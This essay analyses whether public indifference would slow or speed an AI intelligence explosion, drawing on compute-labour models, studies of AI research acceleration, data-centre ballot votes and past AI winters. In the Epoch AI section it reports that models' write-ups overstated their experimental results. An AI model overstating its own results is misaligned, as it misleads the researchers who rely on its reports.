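A developer with expert-level AI would have ample labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the central estimate, OpenAI could lose nine tenths of this capacity and still run the equivalent of about 2 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers employ.

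These researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as

*F* = (*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1−*γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

where *K* is research compute and *γ* is the weight it carries. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for missing chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to queue for chips. The formula takes a simpler form when *σ* is exactly 1: *F* = *K*<sup>*γ*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>.

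As an illustration, suppose labour and computing power carry equal weight and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000.

| *σ* | Research effort after the increase in labour | Loss from halving compute before the increase | Loss from halving compute after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 32 times as much | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 266 times as much | 27% | 2% |

With *σ* at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double research effort. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on *σ*. If labour and computing power are substitutes, *r* must exceed 1. If *σ* equals 1 and the weights are equal, the returns to labour and computing power together must exceed 2. If they are complements, *β* must be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as researchers use them up. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers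 could then produce an explosion without AI.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should buy much more of it per employee. They compared these ratios across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

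Their baseline model treats raw computing power as the input and estimates *σ* at 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. Their alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, and that these experiments become more expensive as AI models grow. It estimates *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments.

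The results differ because the price of raw computing power fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This implies that they were replacing people with chips if the relevant price is that of raw computing power, but that they had no good substitute for computing if it is the price of a near-frontier experiment.

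Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline is also doubtful, because allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not happen if raw computing power is the right input.

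Much depends on whether small experiments predict how large models behave. If a test at a thousandth of the scale is good enough, a developer can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the tests still grow with the models. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and think more research could plausibly improve on this.

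### Where weak demand enters the equations

In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labour is

*L* = *H* + *AK*<sub>inf</sub>/*c*

where *H* is the human staff, *K*<sub>inf</sub> is the computing power available to run AI researchers, and *c* is the computing power each of them needs. If customers stop paying, the developer may eventually have less to spend on staff, on chips for AI researchers and on chips for experiments. Weak demand doesn't change *λ*, *β* or *σ*, because these describe how research works.

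In the table, halving research compute before AI adds much labour reduces research effort by about 30%, whichever value of *σ* is right. Once AI labour is abundant, the loss could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on *σ*. Weak demand can therefore delay the start of an explosion whatever the value of *σ*, but it can slow one already under way only if labour is a poor substitute for chips.

Whether public indifference matters throughout an intelligence explosion depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. If the two are complements, software alone probably can't produce an explosion. Progress then depends on how fast developers can add chips, so customers' money matters a great deal. If the two are good substitutes, an explosion could run on chips that a developer already owns, and a later loss of customers would hardly affect it.

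### How quickly the rounds can follow one another

An intelligence explosion could slow down for reasons unrelated to money. Growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the rounds of self-improvement shorten fast enough, and Ord works out how fast they must shorten. He describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so all the rounds together take four years. If the later rounds instead took a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the time of the first, their total length would grow without limit, and growth would not approach infinity within a finite time.

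Ord thinks rounds will probably reach some minimum length instead. In his sketch, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve and accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

The need for training runs is the most obvious limit on how AI can improve itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after training, or reduce it by making training more efficient, but they don't know how much either method can help. They also name data and hard-to-automate tasks as possible obstacles. The supply of internet text, for example, is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

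Waiting for users would lengthen each round in the same way. If every round doubles *A* and takes three months, *A* grows sixteenfold in a year. If the developer adds a one-month customer trial to each round, it completes three rounds a year instead of four, and *A* grows eightfold. The delay is substantial, but growth is still exponential. A developer that skips the trial because it has no customers would go faster, unless the trial would have taught it something important.

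### Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI

The most thorough outside study of self-improvement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

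The measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers together the figure was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

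METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

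1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
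3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its sample size, wording and lack of detail, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

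Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half once added computing power is counted separately. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles.

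This disagreement matters to the question of public demand because customers' money paid for much of that computing power. Anthropic gained AI labour and chips at the same time, so its record can't show how fast AI would improve itself with a fixed stock of chips. A doubled pace is also not an explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

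In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction (*Research acceleration*, 2026). For every human workday, its research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. This figure measures running time, not discoveries, as Popular AI stresses in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026).

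OpenAI estimates in its November post that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This improvement matters more for long projects than for single tasks. If a project requires four such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, the chance of finishing it without help rose from about 0.3% to 4.5%. The true improvement may be greater, because researchers probably give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

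The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A laboratory can test both kinds of work without outside users, so a shortage of public feedback doesn't explain the gap.

### What AI researchers still do badly

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can come up with a new idea by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for the models to have seen it. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

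The comparison covers only one method, and Epoch AI chose one that had already succeeded. That sets a high standard, because an average human project might not have done much better.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

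These studies suggest AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try or judging the results. That could severely limit the speed-up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing else can proceed in the meantime, research can't become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. More customers wouldn't obviously help, since few of them can tell a promising training method from a poor one.

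### The objection that AI has to learn from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor give a stronger reason to think that users matter. They argue that many abilities improve only when people use a technology in real conditions and its developers learn from the failures. On this view, research can't get far ahead of adoption, because each advance depends on lessons from the use of the last one.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, published in Second Thoughts, illustrates the point by contrasting AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training. It learned by playing against itself, and it could use the rules of chess to determine immediately whether it had won. Waymo's cars go back about twenty years, but when Newman wrote, the company still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow. Its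 engineers had to test each version on real roads, where they met unforeseen problems, such as cars crowding into a parking lot at night and repeatedly honking at one another.

Many kinds of work are more like driving than chess. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also say that much valuable knowledge is secret, or exists only in the habits of an organisation, so a model can't learn it by reading. Learning more about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run such experiments.

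The argument is convincing for products that have to work in hospitals or on roads, but less convincing about public indifference, because feedback from real use doesn't have to come from a large or enthusiastic public. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 uses. A developer needs about 30,000 uses to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and 1,000 employees who each use the model 30 times a day would reach that number in one day.

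Outside users matter more for finding rare mistakes. The same employees would need about 27 years to find a mistake that occurs once in 100 million uses, while a billion weekly users would probably reveal it within days. Losing half of those users would only double the wait. Feedback would run short only if the public were almost completely indifferent, or if the developer needed many examples of something very unusual.

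A developer's employees are few, and they ask its models for different things than nurses or farmers do. But the developer can pay nurses and farmers to test its models, just as a car company can pay test drivers before it has any customers. Weak demand could still reduce feedback by leaving the developer less money to pay testers.

### What a laboratory can check for itself

AI research is unusually easy to test without outsiders. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. The table compares some things a developer might want to check.

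| What the developer wants to improve | How it can check | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code | Run the code and compare the results | None |
| A training method | Train small models, then larger ones | None |
| Mathematics and programming | Check proofs and run tests | None |
| Help with AI research | Let its own researchers use the model | None |
| Legal or medical advice | Pay experts to judge the answers | Some |
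| Reliability in a hospital | Run a trial there | A great deal |

The first four rows cover most of what one round of self-improvement requires. Testing whether a method that works in small models also works in the largest ones is the slowest of these checks, and can take months and many chips. Deciding which problems are worth solving is also hard to test quickly, and the Epoch AI results suggest that agents are weak at this.

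Gains in these areas might spread to other fields in two ways. Newman reports a suggestion that a superhuman programmer would have developed general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. AI researchers might also discover learning algorithms that need fewer examples of any kind. For example, a model could then learn from ten hospital trials what now takes a thousand.

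Ord suggests that AI may stop improving at tasks whose answers a computer can't check, even with unlimited computing power. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and a computer checks each answer. Existing models can't show whether skills learned this way carry over to other tasks, because developers also trained them on text and expert examples from many fields. A model that is good at both programming and law might have learned law from lawyers' examples rather than from its training in programming.

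If improvement in AI research, mathematics and programming carries over little to other fields, self-improvement could still produce systems that are extraordinarily good at those three but not much better than today's at treating patients. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle. Public indifference could then delay advanced AI in medicine by many years without delaying the automation of AI research, because developing medical AI would require hospitals willing to try it.

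## How indifference affects political limits on AI

Public indifference could also bring an intelligence explosion forward. Although developers lose money when customers lose interest, they face less pressure to slow down when voters do. Indifference would remove a source of delay if an attentive public would have demanded limits on AI and governments would have responded with limits that worked.

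The effect depends on what people would otherwise have felt. If indifference replaces enthusiasm, AI revenue falls but pressure for limits does not, because enthusiasts weren't asking for limits. If indifference replaces opposition, pressure for limits falls and revenue may not, because many opponents of the industry use its products. In 2026 about 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI, and 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Unless voters differ greatly from other adults, more than a third of people must both use generative AI and oppose a local data centre.

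Many people dislike AI without opposing it politically. They tell pollsters that AI worries them but vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. Unlike indifferent people, they have an opinion about AI, but legislators can safely ignore both groups.

### From opinion to delay

Public opinion can slow AI research only through a series of steps:

1. People come to think that AI should develop more slowly or more safely.
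2. The issue gains salience, meaning that people give it weight when they vote or act.
3. Officials start to believe that they will lose votes unless they do something.
4. They pass a law or refuse permits.
5. Developers lose something they need and can't get elsewhere.

Any of these steps can fail. People who want slower AI may care more about rent or health care. They may also not know whom to vote for. In July 2026, 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center, 2026). A governor's order may lapse after an election, and a law may restrict the sale of AI models but not their internal use.

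If people already want limits and each of the four later steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of a delay is about 24%. If indifference cuts the chance of the salience step to 10%, the chance of a delay falls to about 3%.

A ban on building AI would be what Chalmers called active prevention, which he doubted could succeed indefinitely. But a limit that eventually fails can still delay an intelligence explosion for years.

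### Opinion and salience in the polls

Americans favoured caution before AI became an election issue. In an April and May 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a similar result from an online survey of likely voters in September 2026, in which 76% gave priority to safety and 12% to innovation. The earlier question is more informative because it mentions a drawback of the rules. The wording differs too much to reveal a small change in opinion, but large majorities favoured safety in both years.

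Salience rose much more. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. In spring 2026, senior congressional staff still didn't expect them to matter much in the midterm elections. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of these staff put AI or data centres among voters' three most important issues, while 93% included the cost of living. In November, most voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

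| Measures | Question | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | 80% yes |
| Opinion | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | 76% safety |
| Opinion | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | People who voted, November 2026 | 76% yes |
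| Salience | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Senior congressional staff, spring 2026 | 6% named AI or data centres |
| Salience | What is the most important issue facing the country? | Voters, October 2026 | 3% named AI data centres |
| Salience | How much did AI and data centres affect your vote for Congress? | People who voted, November 2026 | 56% crucial or major factor |

The figures of 3% and 56%, though only a few weeks apart, are compatible because each person named one issue in October, while voters in November could call several things a major factor. Someone angry about electricity prices might have named the cost of living in October and still counted data centres as a major factor in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial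 issue.

It is less clear that people have come to care about self-improving AI, since none of these questions covers it separately from data centres. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos that AI development should slow down, but AI is not yet among the issues voters raise first, according to AI Directory's summary of a report in The Verge. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Seven weeks later, Republicans lost the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia to Democrats who had campaigned against data centres.

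### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

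Some measures were much stronger than others. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. Some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1,400 megawatts, residents approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

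Voters' reported motives for opposing data centres have little to do with what AI might become. According to Reason, voters worry most that data centres will raise electricity prices. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Critics also complain about noise, water use and how few people the finished buildings employ.

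People can restrain AI developers without caring about AI. When a data centre raises electricity bills, residents who never use a chatbot also pay more, and they have less reason to accept the increase than people who use AI all day. Indifference to AI could therefore strengthen opposition to data centres, which weakens the argument that indifference removes restraints on developers.

It is hard to say how many races the issue of data centres decided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favouring rapid AI development. But the party was unpopular for many reasons, and its members were more likely than Democrats to support data centres. Reason magazine notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents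 had turned against data centres too.

### A pause that ended after the election

Officials acted as if the issue mattered. In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026, while running for re-election, he had paused approvals to power up new large data centres. On 21 September he also paused approval of their environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest in a series of escalating efforts ahead of the election.

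From the start, the Texas pause on data center approvals left out many projects, though about 300 large ones faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Some construction permits then got through the environmental agency's automated filing system despite the September order. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency shut the system down and suspended 17 approvals.

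Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted he would lift the pause after the election. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. One of the first permits was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

Hinojosa has promised a moratorium that would last until the legislature passes new protections. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can replace Abbott's orders at once. Passing laws will be harder because Republicans still control the state Senate, and slower because bills that pass in spring generally won't take effect until September.

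### How much construction the votes could delay

In nine states, the current or incoming governor has ordered or pledged a pause on new data centres. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, calculates that these states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than half of it in Texas. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45% of US capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

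These percentages exaggerate the likely effect. Thomas stresses that the governors promised pauses rather than bans, and that pauses are less likely to affect the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide. Much of the remaining planned capacity may never be built anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts over a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of large projects waiting for grid connections in the United States, and considers the vast majority highly speculative.

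Two days before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) reported in SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 was under construction. They considered 2028 much less secure. They expected the country to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, close to 30% of it in Texas, but builders had not started on most of this.

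Suppose Hinojosa stops all approvals from her first day until 1 September 2027, about seven and a half months. If every Texas project due in 2028 slipped by that much, American capacity due that year would arrive a little over two months late on average. But few projects may slip that much. Barkin and colleagues studied about 20 gigawatts of projects in places with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay, because most projects had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until the restriction had expired. If the same proportion held in Texas, the average delay would be about five days.

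A statewide freeze is probably harder to avoid than a county's, so the true figure should be somewhere in between, and pauses in other states would add to it. The effect on AI research would be even smaller if frontier developers outbid other customers for the remaining capacity.

### Whether construction moves elsewhere

Developers can also build where local people have less power to refuse. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes several ways this already happens. A 2025 law in West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, including zoning and noise limits. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May 2026 against advancing a data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved a data centre on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city.

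Other communities want the investment. Meta has committed more than $50 billion to a site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty.

Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) explains that restrictions could push data centers farther from cities, force developers to provide their own power, raise the cost of computing and lengthen construction. A developer in a close race might lose a few months this way even if it eventually built everything it had planned. But Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slowing construction won't stop the overall demand for computing power.

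Pauses on data center construction also don't affect existing chips. If AI researchers can make good use of the chips a developer already has, a town that blocks a new data center does little to slow self-improvement.

### Who is asking for restraint

The most direct calls for limits on self-improvement come from employees and leaders of AI companies, not from these voters. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

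Besides the 60-to-90-day waiting period, Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. He described the revolt against data centres as an early sign of a much bigger political upheaval over AI.

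His party will control both chambers of that Congress, but either bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national pause on new AI data centres, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the proposal was widely viewed as unlikely to advance.

### Limits without public pressure

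Limits on AI don't always require public pressure. Anthropic chose to postpone a training run, and officials can act on their own worries. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Congress had passed no new law, and the congressional survey that spring suggests few politicians expected AI to matter to voters.

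That restriction lasted less than three weeks. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't by itself stop its developer from using it for research. A rule that slowed self-improvement would have to cover internal use, which the public can't see and has little reason to complain about. Employees and government evaluators can notice it much more easily, so such a rule may depend more on them than on voters.

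Insiders may still settle for weak rules if the public isn't paying attention. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic agreed to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws. These critics were specialists, but legislators have more reason to listen to specialists when voters care about the subject.

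### The case against limits

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance through requirements that new competitors can't afford. This is a reasonable worry about rules that a leading developer proposes, but it applies much less to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop the leading developers too.

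A more general objection is that American limits could let China build self-improving AI first, which would change who builds it without delaying it much. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

Amodei writes that Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind American ones. If that is right, even a ten-year American ban would delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

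An agreement between the United States and China would avoid the problem. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Leaders who fear losing control of AI could make such an agreement whether or not their publics care.

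### Weighing lost restraint against lost money

Let *M* be the delay that indifference causes by reducing developers' revenue, and let *L* be the delay that a political limit would cause. If indifference lowers the chance of that limit by *p*, the expected net delay is

*M* − *pL*

A negative result means indifference brings the intelligence explosion forward. The table reuses two earlier figures: a delay of about 15 months if growth in research compute halves, and about four months for a 60-day waiting period. The other figures are illustrative.

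| Limit that indifference makes less likely | *M* | *L* | *p* | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 15 months | 4 months | 50% | 13 months later |
| 60-day wait | 1 month | 4 months | 50% | 1 month earlier |
| Ten-year American ban, with China a year behind | 15 months | 12 months | 20% | about 13 months later |
| Ten-year international ban | 15 months | 120 months | 20% | 9 months earlier |

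If indifference greatly reduces AI developers' revenue, the resulting delay outweighs the loss of modest regulation, even if indifference makes that regulation much less likely. The loss of regulation matters more if the limits would have been long-lasting and international, or if developers lose little revenue.

Public indifference might cost developers little revenue, because firms and a small group of heavy users pay for most advanced AI. But every adult citizen can influence political limits by voting. If firms kept buying and voters lost interest, research would have as much money as before and fewer limits. Indifference would then hasten an intelligence explosion, though perhaps only by weeks if engaged voters would have secured just a few pauses in data center construction.

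Public indifference would be more likely to delay an intelligence explosion if it spread to firms, or if public concern would never have led to effective limits anyway. It would make almost no difference if a developer could improve its AI with the chips it already had and no likely law covered internal use.

Political opposition can also reduce the money available to developers, which makes *L* larger. Two days after the November elections, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell more than 4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States*, put the loss at $2.3 trillion and attributed it to expectations of tighter regulation. One day's trading is weak evidence about long-term investment. But if investors continued to expect tighter rules, developers would find it harder to raise money, even in states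 that welcomed them. They would not face this difficulty if the public were indifferent.

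## What happened when interest in earlier technologies fell

Governments and companies withdrew much of their funding for AI research in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers call these periods "AI winters". Crewed flights to the Moon stopped for much longer, from 1972 to 2026. Yet the United States built the atomic bomb without public demand, because the public didn't know about the project. More recently, Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite weak sales.

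### The AI winters

In 1966, a committee of seven scientists reported to the US government on machine translation. The committee was very sceptical of the results so far, and the government sharply cut its funding for the subject.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned a review of the whole field of AI. It chose James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that he agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He found that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers had promised.

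One reason he gave was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program has 30 possible actions at every step. Planning one step further ahead multiplies the work by 30, so even a computer ten times as fast can't do it in the same time.

The Council published Lighthill's review, with comments by four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. The British government nevertheless ended its support for AI research at most universities. A few groups carried on, notably in Edinburgh, and large-scale funding returned about ten years later.

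In the United States, the armed forces paid for much of the research. A 1969 law required the Defense Department to fund only work with a direct military purpose, and its research agency, DARPA, became less willing to support open-ended projects. In the mid-1970s, DARPA stopped funding a speech-recognition programme that had cost about $3 million a year. The best systems could understand speakers only if they used a small vocabulary and a restricted grammar.

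International rivalry helped end the first winter. Japan announced an ambitious plan for intelligent computers, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Companies also began buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of these ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time.

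The market for Lisp machines was small, with perhaps 7,000 sold by 1988, and it collapsed when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs. Lisp Machines, Inc., one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt in 1987. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

The general public had little to do with either AI winter. Officials and business customers lost interest, some of the customers because they had found better computers. Their disappointment mostly followed slow progress rather than causing it. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) describes this as the usual pattern, in which promising advances fail to deliver and the people paying for them become disillusioned. The loss of funding then slows progress further, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lost interest from that of the original technical problem.

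Interest can also cool without causing an AI winter. In October 2025, Goldman reported growing scepticism among customers and investors, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times as high a year later.

### Whether AI lacked money or computing power

Interest in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest kind couldn't learn some very basic functions. Interest revived in 1986 with a practical method for training larger networks, then faded again in the 1990s.

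A few groups kept working on neural networks. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits. By around 2000, systems based on this work were reading at least a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto continued its research with modest public grants. In 2012, Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in a competition to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry, and investment in neural networks rose sharply.

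AlexNet took five or six days to train on two graphics chips made for video games, which cost about $500 each. The table gives estimates of how long the same training run would have taken on earlier computers if it had used the same fraction of their maximum speed.

| Computer | Year | Maximum calculations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 1.9 billion | about 25 years |
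| ASCI White | 2000 | 12.3 trillion | about a day and a half |
| Two gaming graphics chips | 2010 | 3.2 trillion | five or six days |

Greater interest could not have produced AlexNet in the 1980s, because even the Cray-2, the fastest computer in the world when it appeared, was too slow to train it. By 2000 the US government could have trained it on ASCI White, a $110 million machine for simulating nuclear weapons. Lack of interest could therefore have delayed AlexNet, which appeared in 2012, by up to about 12 years.

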